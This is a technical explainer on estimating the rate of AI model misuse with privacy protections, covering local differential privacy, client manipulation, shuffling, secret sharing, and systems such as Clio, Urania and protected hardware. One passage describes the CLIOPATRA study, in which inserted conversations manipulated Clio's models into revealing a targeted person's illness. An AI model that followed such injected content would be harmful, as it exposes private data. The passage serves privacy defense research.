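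The collector removed much of the rise by subtracting the lowest estimate from all of them and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This cut the rises to between 43 and 46 points. The correction is useless for a yes/no flag because, with only two categories, it always sets the smaller share to 0% and the larger to 100%.

### Proving that the noise is honest

A collector could instead require each client to prove that it added the noise correctly. *Preventing Manipulation Attack in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism* (2021) showed how to do this without revealing the client's data. The newest version comes from Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*. It uses three messages:

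1. The client chooses a random number and sends a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that fixes both this number and the client's true value without revealing them.
2. The server sends a random number of its own.
3. The client computes its report from its value and the two random numbers. It sends the report with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was correct and reveals nothing else.

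The order matters because a client that saw the server's number first could choose its own number to get the report it wanted. Neither side controls the noise as long as the other chooses its number honestly.

The proof shows that the report follows from some flag, but not that the classifier produced that flag. Sun and colleagues mention protocols that rule out made-up flags by requiring authenticated inputs. For a misuse flag, somebody would have to certify the classifier's output on a prompt that only the client has seen.

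A client can also compute its report and decide whether to send it after seeing the result, which Sun and colleagues call selective dropout. Suppose 10,000 unflagged clients claim to be flagged, randomize that claim correctly and withhold every report that comes out as "no". At ε = 1 the estimate rises by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.16 if all of them could send "yes". At ε = 0.1 it rises by 0.55 points instead of 1.05. The server could detect that some clients had committed and then sent no report, but it could not distinguish a deliberate withdrawal from a lost connection.

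Sun and colleagues proved that for some methods with k categories, the worst-case error dishonest clients cause falls by a factor of about √k if they can only drop out selectively and can't send false reports. For a list of a thousand web pages, that factor is roughly 30. They acknowledge that yes/no randomized response is harder, because selective dropout there does damage of the same order as sending whatever reports they like.

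An earlier protocol, Verity, prevents selective dropout by having the client compute on encrypted data, so that it never sees its own report. For a single yes/no report, Verity took about 24 minutes on the client and nearly 25 on the server. If each server handled one client at a time, the provider in the running example would need about 24,000 servers working all week, or about 470 if each client reported only once a year. Sun and colleagues' protocol takes less than half a second per client on average, but they built it for methods with many categories.

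### Attested software

Cheu and colleagues advise collectors who worry about manipulation to enforce correct randomization, for instance through software attestation. The client's hardware would certify which code the client is running, as a trusted execution environment does, and the collector would accept reports only from the approved app.

Attestation can cover the classifier as well as the noise, so it can prevent false flags that a proof of correct randomization would let through. It works only if the hardware resists tampering by its owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. It also covers only use within the approved app. Someone who runs the same model in another program sends no attested report, so their use is missing from the data instead of falsely reported.

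This table compares the largest average rise that 10,000 unflagged clients could cause under each defense.

| Defense | What the collector has to assume | Rise at ε = 1 (percentage points) | Rise at ε = 0.1 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.16 | 1.05 |
| Proof of correct noise, report visible to the client | The cryptography is sound | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Proof of correct noise, report hidden from the client | The same, and clients can afford the computing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
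| Attested app and classifier | The hardware is intact | 0 | 0 |

Even when the report is hidden, 10,000 clients can double the estimated rate or, if they are the flagged ones, reduce it to zero. Cryptographic methods that add up exact answers and reveal only the total also avoid the magnification, because the collector does not have to rescale a weak signal.

### Finding and repairing false reports

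Other defenses leave the client alone and look for oddities in what arrives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, developed one for methods in which each report is a long string of bits. Honest noise produces a predictable spread in the number of 1s per report, and fake reports tend to disturb it. In most of their tests of the standard attack, their detector had an F1 score of about 0.8, compared with about 0.3 for the method of Cao and colleagues. (F1 combines the share of fake users found with the share of accusations that were right, and its maximum is 1.)

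None of this helps with a yes/no flag, because a one-bit report has no internal pattern to inspect. Li and colleagues say that their fake-user detection does not apply when each user reports a single value. They also note that clients who falsify only their input behave exactly like honest ones, so no statistical test can find them without the true data.

Their second test checks the estimates instead of individual users. If the larger estimated counts add up to more people than took part, something has probably inflated them. This test was right in almost every setting they tried. But for a yes/no flag, the two estimated counts always add up to the number of clients, so the test can raise an alarm only when one count is negative. It would miss an attack that raised the flagged rate from 0.1% to 5%.

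Repeated reports can help the collector detect false ones. At ε = 1, an honest unflagged client has less than a one in ten million chance of sending "no" in all 52 weeks of a year, so a client that did so would look suspicious. At ε = 0.1, half a year of "no" would be enough to raise suspicion, because honest reports are closer to coin tosses. The check requires the collector to link each client's reports, which weakens privacy, and it catches only clients whose answers never vary. It doesn't work with memoization, because honest clients may also repeat one stored answer all year.

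Researchers have also tried to repair estimates after an attack. LDPRecover, the best known of these methods, treats the observed shares as a mixture of genuine and fake ones and tries to separate them. Results vary with the task. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) used LDPRecover after simpler defenses failed or worked poorly against attacks on rankings. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) found it largely ineffective for questions such as how many people are in an age range, and in one protocol it added substantial variance. Li and colleagues concluded that the most useful part of such repairs is requiring shares to be non-negative and add up to 100%. The estimates for a yes/no flag already add up to 100%, so the only correction left is to replace a negative rate with zero.

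Even if a provider cannot find the false reports, it can calculate how much error they might cause by assuming a limit on the share of dishonest clients. If at most 0.1% of clients are dishonest, the average estimate at ε = 1 can be wrong by up to 0.16 percentage points in either direction. In the invented week described earlier, this would widen the 95% interval from 0.066%–0.185% to 0%–0.34%. At ε = 0.1, dishonest clients alone could shift the average estimate by up to 1.05 points in either direction, which is ten times the true rate.

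### Missing reports

Some clients will send no report because the user has opted out, removed the reporting code or not opened the app. If whether a client reports is unrelated to its flag, missing reports only make the estimate less precise. But people who misuse a model have more reason than others to opt out, so the estimate may also be too low.

Let a be the probability that a flagged client reports and b the probability that an unflagged one does. Flagged clients that report then make up a share pa of all clients, and unflagged clients that report make up a share (1 − p)b. The flagged rate among reporting clients is therefore

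p′ = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

The bias is the difference between this and the true rate:

p′ − p = −p(1 − p)(b − a) / [pa + (1 − p)b].

For a rare flag, p′ is close to p × a/b. Suppose 0.1% of 10 million clients are flagged, and half of the flagged clients (a = 0.5) and 90% of the unflagged ones (b = 0.9) report. The collector receives 8,996,000 reports, 5,000 of them from flagged clients, and the estimate averages 0.056% instead of 0.1%. The formula doesn't depend on ε or n, so weakening privacy or adding clients doesn't change the bias.

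The provider cannot detect this from the reports, because a true rate of 0.056% with equal participation would produce the same number of reports and the same expected share of yeses. Without any assumption about the 1,004,000 missing clients, any number of them could have had a flag. Even with no privacy noise, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.05% to about 10%.

Changes in who reports can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose 90% of clients, flagged or not, report until the provider announces a crackdown, after which only half of the flagged clients do. The estimated rate of misuse falls by 44% even if nobody has changed how they use the model, and the provider may conclude that its new safeguard works.

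A missing report can also reveal more about a client than a submitted one. At these participation rates, 50% of flagged clients are missing, compared with 10% of unflagged clients, so a missing report multiplies the odds that a client is flagged by 5. A "yes" at ε = 1 multiplies them by 2.7.

Missing reports are not magnified as long as the collector divides by the number of reports it received. If it divided by all 10 million clients, it would count each missing report as a "no" with a value of −0.58, and the estimate in this example would be −5.8%.

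A provider could reduce the bias by making reporting a condition of using the app, although some users would then switch to modified versions. It could also compare participation across countries or app versions. Large differences could be a sign of bias, but even if participation were equal across countries, flagged and unflagged users within each country might still report at different rates.

### What happened when people did the randomizing

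Survey researchers have dealt for decades with people who do not follow randomized-response instructions. Most studies compare the method with direct questions and assume that the higher estimate of an embarrassing behavior is the more accurate one. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested that assumption by asking people about something the researchers could check.

They recruited 6,505 Americans online and analyzed the answers of 6,152. Each played one of two dice games with a $2 prize. In the prediction game, players privately guessed the result of a roll and then said whether they had been right, so the researchers could only estimate from the laws of chance how many had cheated. In the other game, players had to roll a six, and the software recorded the roll. Afterwards, the survey asked whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of three indirect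 methods:

- With forced response, a random instruction told players to answer the question, tick "yes" or tick "no".
- With the unrelated-question method, chance decided whether they answered the question about cheating or a harmless one.
- With the crosswise model, they said only whether their answers to the cheating question and to a question about a parent's birthday were the same or different.

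| Method | Estimated cheating, prediction game (true rate about 25%) | Estimated cheating, roll-a-six game (true rate about 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Below 5% | About 5% |
| Forced response | Below 5% | Slightly below zero |
| Unrelated question | Below 5% | About 5% |
| Crosswise model | Just over 15% | About 8 points too high |

The negative estimate indicates that some people ticked "no" when told to tick "yes", as a client that always sends "no" would.

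In the prediction game, the crosswise model's estimate came closest to the true rate of cheating, partly because it misclassified honest players. It identified almost 30% of the cheaters, compared with 10% for the direct question, but it also classified about 11% of the honest players as cheaters. Since honest players were three quarters of the sample, those misclassified made up about half of the estimate. None of the indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than a direct question.

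Other researchers defend the crosswise model. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive road traffic behavior and told some of them to make themselves look good. These instructions badly distorted the answers to direct questions but left the crosswise estimates unchanged. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tried to separate honest admissions from random answers and concluded in favor of the method. However, the 2021 study had no record of which students had committed the offense. It treated the higher crosswise estimates as presumably more valid, the same assumption that failed in the dice games.

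Software avoids the errors that survey respondents make when they misunderstand the instructions or feel uneasy about giving a false "yes", but bugs can have similar effects. A client that sends a random bit instead of following the procedure counts on average as half a flagged client at any ε. If a bug did this on 0.1% of clients, the estimate would rise by 0.05 percentage points, half the true rate. An error of that size might be tolerable in a survey of something more common, such as tax evasion, but not in an estimate of rare misuse.

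People still decide whether to leave reporting on, so the surveys are more relevant here. Höglinger and Jann cite studies in which respondents had limited trust in the protection from randomizing. They also suggest that some cheaters in the roll-a-six game lied because randomizing hid their answers, and that they might have confessed if asked directly because the software could check the roll. It would therefore be risky for a provider to assume that strong privacy will persuade people who misuse its model to keep sending reports. Deliberate manipulation is also a bigger threat than in a survey, where each person usually gives one answer, because one person can run thousands of clients.

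A provider can also adapt Höglinger and Jann's way of checking answers by installing the app on its own test devices, entering prompts that the classifier is known to flag or to pass, and comparing the estimate with the true rate. This would expose many software bugs, but it would not show how many of the users who switched reporting off had misused the model.

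## Other ways to count without reading prompts

Under local differential privacy, all 10 million clients in the running example add noise, and the false yeses from unflagged clients far outnumber the true ones. If a trusted party adds up the true flags first, it can protect everyone by adding a single random number to the total. This reduces the error by a factor of about 2,000, but users have to trust the organization or system that adds up the flags.

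### Noise on the total

Suppose a trusted party counts the flagged clients and adds one draw of Laplace noise before publishing the count. Changing one client's flag changes the count by 1, so noise with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|) satisfies central differential privacy at ε. The variance of this noise is

∫ z² (ε/2)e^(−ε|z|) dz = 2/ε².

The standard deviation of the count is therefore √2/ε. Dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the share:

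√2/(nε).

At ε = 0.1, central noise typically moves the count by 14 clients. In the running example, that is 0.00014 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for local noise. This advantage grows with the number of clients, n, because the central error shrinks as 1/n and the local error only as 1/√n.

A provider could give up some of this accuracy for a much stricter privacy guarantee. If it spread a privacy budget of 0.1 over a year of weekly counts, each count would get an ε of about 0.002 and have a standard error of about 735 clients, or 7% of the flagged rate.

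Central noise also works for small groups. When the regulator surveyed 10,000 developers at ε = 1, local noise gave a standard error of about 96 developers, while central noise would give about 1.4.

However, the trusted party needs the true flags, so the developer of a model that runs on people's phones would have to create a list of flagged users. Shuffling and secret sharing recover much of the accuracy without giving anyone that list.

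### Removing the senders' names

With shuffling, clients still add noise, but much less. Each client runs randomized response at a fairly large ε, written ε₀ here. A separate service, the shuffler, removes everything that identifies the senders and mixes up the order of the reports before passing them on. For a yes/no flag, the collector learns only the total number of reported yeses.

At ε₀ = 4.5, a client reverses its flag about 1.1% of the time. This is equivalent to sending a fair coin flip 2.2% of the time and the truth otherwise, so about 220,000 of the 10 million clients send coin flips. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, call these reports clones because they look the same as reports from the person an observer is trying to find. The clones make the total vary by about 330, while one person's flag changes it by about 1.

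Their theorem applies to any method that satisfies ε₀-LDP. After shuffling, the reports satisfy differential privacy except with a small probability δ, at

ε ≤ ln(1 + [(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)] × [8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n]),

provided that ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))).

Take ε₀ = 4.5, n = 10 million and δ = 1 in 100 million:

1. The first bracket is 89/91, or 0.978.
2. The second is 8√(90 × 19.8)/3,162 plus a negligible term, or 0.107.
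3. Their product is 0.105, and ln(1.105) is about 0.1.

The shuffled reports therefore have an ε of 0.1, while the estimate has the same standard error as randomized response with an ε of 4.5. That error is 0.0034 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the flagged rate.

The true ε is even lower. For a yes/no flag, approximating the total by a normal distribution gives an ε of about 0.012 in the same case. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) looks for tighter general bounds by connecting the clone argument with an older one, the privacy blanket.

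Shuffling needs many clients. For 10,000 developers at ε₀ = 1, the bound falls only to 0.24. Shuffling also needs enough false reports. At ε₀ = 14, only about eight of the 10 million clients would send one, so shuffling would hide almost nothing. Fake clients run by the collector don't help hide the real reports, because the collector knows what the fake ones sent.

If the shuffler secretly gives the collector the senders' names, users keep only their local guarantee, which is weak. At ε₀ = 4.5, a "yes" raises the probability that the flag is true from 0.1% to about 8%. The shuffler therefore has to be independent of the collector.

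### Adding up secret shares

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, divides the work between two or more servers run by different organizations. Each client splits its flag, written as 1 or 0, into random-looking numbers called shares and sends one to each server. The shares add up to the flag if one ignores multiples of a fixed number, which is 100 in this small example:

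| Client | True flag | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 1 | 24 | 77 |

Each server alone has only random numbers. Adding their totals gives 24 + 77 = 101, and dropping the hundred leaves 1, so one client had a flag. With 10 million clients, the fixed number, which is 100 in this example, has to be larger than 10 million.

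A dishonest client could send shares that add up to 5,000, and neither server would notice by looking at its own share. Prio therefore requires a proof that the hidden value x satisfies x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. In outline:

1. The client chooses two polynomials, f and g, that equal x and x − 1 at an agreed point and are otherwise random. It multiplies them to get a third, h.
2. It splits the polynomials into shares for the servers.
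3. The servers choose a random point that the client could not have predicted, and each calculates its shares of f, g and h there.
4. They exchange masked values to check that f × g = h at the random point and that h is zero at the agreed one.
5. If either check fails, they discard the report.

Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false h almost certainly fails the check. The check reveals whether the report is valid but not whether it is a 0 or a 1. A client can still lie about its flag, but the lie's effect on the count isn't magnified as it is with local noise.

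If all the servers collude, they can add each client's shares together and read every flag without users being able to notice. A single honest server prevents this, so a provider would need a partner that users trust not to collude with it. The accuracy of the total depends on every server, since any of them could alter its own sum.

Secret sharing alone does not give differential privacy. If the exact total rises from 10,000 to 10,001 when one person joins, anyone who knows who joined also learns that person's flag. To prevent this, each server can add Laplace noise to its own total before the totals are combined. With two servers, each has to add enough noise for full protection, because the other could subtract the noise it added itself. At ε = 0.1, the standard error is then 20 clients, compared with 14 if only one server added noise.

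Another form of secure aggregation uses one server. Pairs of clients agree on random numbers, which one client adds to its report and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) object in *Confidential Federated Computations* that such methods scale poorly and are open to Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake clients. A provider that controlled every client but one could subtract their known reports and read the last person's flag. In response, some systems have each client add a small portion of the noise, so the total has about as much noise as under central differential privacy.

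The table compares these methods at ε = 0.1 in the running example. It includes central noise inside protected hardware, which Google already uses.

| Method | What keeps the true flags secret | Standard error (percentage points) | Same, in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local noise | The client's own software | 0.32 | 31,600 |
| Shuffling, ε₀ = 4.5 | A shuffler that does not reveal the senders | 0.0034 | 340 |
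| Two servers with secret shares | At least one honest server | 0.0002 | 20 |
| Central noise in protected hardware | The chip maker and the published code | 0.00014 | 14 |
| Central noise at the provider | The provider | 0.00014 | 14 |

### Clio

AI companies have built several systems that analyze conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio appears to be the only one with published results on misuse, and it has no formal privacy guarantee.

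*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. A clustering algorithm groups similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a description. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that still contain private information. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, the system reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

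Differential privacy is difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so Tamkin and colleagues instead relied on several imperfect safeguards in a row and tested the result.

Anthropic's safety team used Clio to find misuse that looks harmless in a single conversation. In one group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated and banned the accounts for coordinated abuse. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude, and a network using the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

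For these investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. The banned networks are therefore evidence that clustering can find misuse, but not that it can do so with Clio's full privacy protections.

Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its misuse classifiers. Claude scored a random sample of conversations for how concerning they were, and the team compared the average score in each group with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their résumés and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

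None of this produced an overall misuse rate. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio, which identifies patterns across many conversations, is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could defeat Clio's safeguards. They built a local copy of Clio, added synthetic medical conversations to real public ones, and inserted conversations that manipulated the models. In some cases the published descriptions then revealed the illness of a person they had targeted. This became much rarer as the number of conversations grew, but still happened in their largest test, with 100,000 conversations.

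Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in a pilot program, and reported that external auditors had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not cover the case of someone who could both insert conversations and read the results, a case that wider access makes more likely. Central differential privacy would limit what such a person could learn about any one conversation, regardless of how well the models followed their instructions.

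### Urania

Google's Urania adds that guarantee to a system much like Clio. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe the steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and another model turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A differentially private algorithm finds the centers of groups of similar conversations, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
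3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts.
5. Another model writes a description of each group from its most common keywords, without access to the conversations.

The total ε is the sum of the values for the centers, sizes and keywords, plus any ε used to build the keyword list. The final step adds nothing to this total, because a computation that uses only differentially private results cannot reveal more than those results do.

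The evaluation used a public collection of chatbot conversations. It compared Urania's descriptions with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio:

| Setting | ε for group centers | ε for keywords | Topic overlap with the non-private descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 0.27 |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |

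Group sizes and the keyword list each added 1 to ε, so even the "high privacy" setting had a total ε of 5. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 in the first row to about 300 in the last. The descriptions were also vague. A conversation in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

A language model acting as judge still chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu (2025) suggest in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that relying on common keywords made the descriptions more concise. But when the judge scored each description separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

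The evidence from the privacy test is weaker than the mathematical guarantee. Liu and colleagues tested whether a detector could tell from the descriptions if a sensitive conversation was among 100 synthetic ones. The detector scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against the non-private system. Guessing would score 0.5. With 200 runs, half of which included the sensitive conversation, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

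Urania's grouping limits how well it can measure misuse more than its noise does. At ε = 1, the noise changes a group's size by only one or two conversations, but a rare kind of misuse may never get a group of its own. A provider that already has a classifier can skip the grouping and add noise to the number of flags.

Google's newer system, described in *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to propose topics from noisy keyword counts. In tests on bank queries, film reviews, news and other texts, Urania's quality fell quickly at small ε, while Calliope's topics mostly became broader. With complete privacy, Calliope would return the topics that the model predicts people discuss. The result could be a plausible list of misuses, but it would provide no evidence of whether any of them had occurred.

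### An ε of 0.04 for two million conversations

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November 2026, is the largest study to use Urania so far. The researchers analyzed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups and estimated how often people asked for each of 21 features, such as a new background or a meme format.

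Their section on privacy accounting gives a total ε of at most 0.04 for all the published statistics, with δ = 0. It attributes no specific part of the budget to each step, but it does say that conversations entered the analysis by Poisson subsampling. This means that each conversation had the same independent chance, q, of selection. A conversation outside the sample cannot affect the results, so an analysis that spends ε′ on the sample has a smaller ε for the full collection:

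ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε′ − 1)).

The section does not give q or ε′, but under the formula, an analysis with ε′ = 1 would reach the published total of 0.04 if it sampled 1 conversation in 42, and one with ε′ = 4 would reach it if it sampled 1 in about 1,300. The ε within the sample can therefore be much larger than the published total, which may explain how Urania produced detailed groups at 0.04 when Cohen and colleagues found that it did badly at 0.1. The protection also requires that nobody who reads the results knows which conversations were in the sample.

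The privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so somebody with 100 conversations in the period could have a total ε of up to 4. The guarantee does not restrict what Google's own systems can read.

The study measured how people use image tools and did not look for misuse. But its yes/no features resemble flags, and some were rare, such as meme formats, which appeared in 0.7% of conversations in the United States. A provider could use a model in the same way to flag conversations that broke a usage rule, although Tucker-Ray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the model's answers by reading conversations.

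Subsampling makes sense when a language model must analyze each conversation at some expense, but it is wasteful for counting flags that already exist. In the running example, selecting 1 client in 42 and adding noise at ε′ = 1 would give a standard error of about 6% of the flagged rate, nearly all of it from sampling. Counting everyone and adding noise at ε = 0.04 would reduce the standard error to 0.35% of that rate.

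### Counting inside protected hardware

Urania protects people from readers of the published results, but Google still holds the conversations. For data on people's phones, Google has a system that is meant to keep the data from Google as well. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe it:

1. The phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it and how much noise they must add.
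2. A key service, itself inside a trusted execution environment, releases the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A language model inside protected hardware classifies each upload separately.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the results and adds noise.
5. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals.

Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software appear in a public log. Outsiders can compare the entries with the published source code. The key service also tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result, so Google cannot average out the noise by repeating the analysis.

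Google has used the system, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, to estimate which topics people record in its Recorder app. It has not published a misuse rate from the system, but estimating one would require few changes, since the model could return a flag instead of a topic. The error would be the same as with centrally added noise, about 14 clients at ε = 0.1. A model on a server can also be larger than one on a phone, which might reduce the false positives that make up half of the flags in the running example.

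Each upload currently counts as a separate unit, so someone who uploads weekly has only event-level privacy. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues plan to let several uploads from one person form a single unit. In October 2026, Google Research announced a related system for training models in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, by contrast, produces alerts about particular customers instead of a noisy rate.

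### Can users trust the hardware?

Protected hardware gives the accuracy of a trusted collector only if it works. Information can leak even if nobody breaks the encryption, because an operator can observe the length of the encrypted data, how long a program runs and which parts of memory it uses. For example, if the classifier took longer on flagged conversations, its running time could reveal the flag. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent such leaks, and say the problem needs continuing research and engineering. Adding noise to the published total does not prevent these leaks, because they happen before the total is published.

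Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code is safe. Miller found that professionals had audited the protected software of several smaller AI providers only once, in 2025, and that audit covered just one component the providers share. Volunteers had warned about NEAR AI's unprotected control route in August, three months before the attack there, but they missed two other steps the attacker used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw in another company's encryption.

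Defenders can answer that outsiders found these problems because the code and certificates were public. With an ordinary server, users simply have to trust the company. Miller also argues that the hardware should have stopped the breach at Phala if the company had used it properly. This argument defends the chips more than the services built on them, and a user's privacy depends on both.

Users also depend on the chip maker. Google's design assumes that the hardware maker and the company running the analysis are independent and do not collude. A maker that leaked its signing keys, or gave them to a government, could let someone forge a certificate for code that copies every prompt. People already trust the company that made their phone, which can expose only the phones it sells, but a flaw in a server chip could expose everyone whose data the server processes.

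In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, question whether protected servers solve the privacy problem of AI features in messaging apps. They are less concerned about features that run entirely on the user's device.

### When local noise is the better choice

Local noise needs no partner organization, special hardware or shuffler, and each client sends a single bit. A small developer could add it to an app in an afternoon. Researchers can check how the noise is added on their own devices, as Tang and colleagues did when they reverse-engineered Apple's software. To check a server, researchers need its operator's cooperation or a certificate they trust.

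Local noise also leaves no exact flags outside the client for anyone to steal or demand. A court could order a provider to hand over its list of flagged users, or the operators of both servers in a Prio system to hand over their shares. With local noise at ε = 1, the court would get only reports that reveal very little about any one client. Because clients add the noise before sending their reports, the reports stay protected even if the provider's owners or promises, or the law, later change.

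The loss of accuracy is acceptable when the behavior is common. If 10% of the 10 million clients had a flag, the standard error at ε = 1 would be 0.3% of the rate. At a flagged rate of 0.1%, it is 30% of the rate, so local noise is worth using only if users would reject every trusted counter, or if the provider only needs to know whether the rate has tripled.

A provider that can arrange a shuffler can have both kinds of protection. With ε₀ = 2, a client that reports "yes" is almost certainly unflagged, even if the shuffler reveals who sent each report. If the shuffler works, the bound gives an ε of about 0.02 for everyone, and the standard error is 13% of the flagged rate, the same as with local noise alone.
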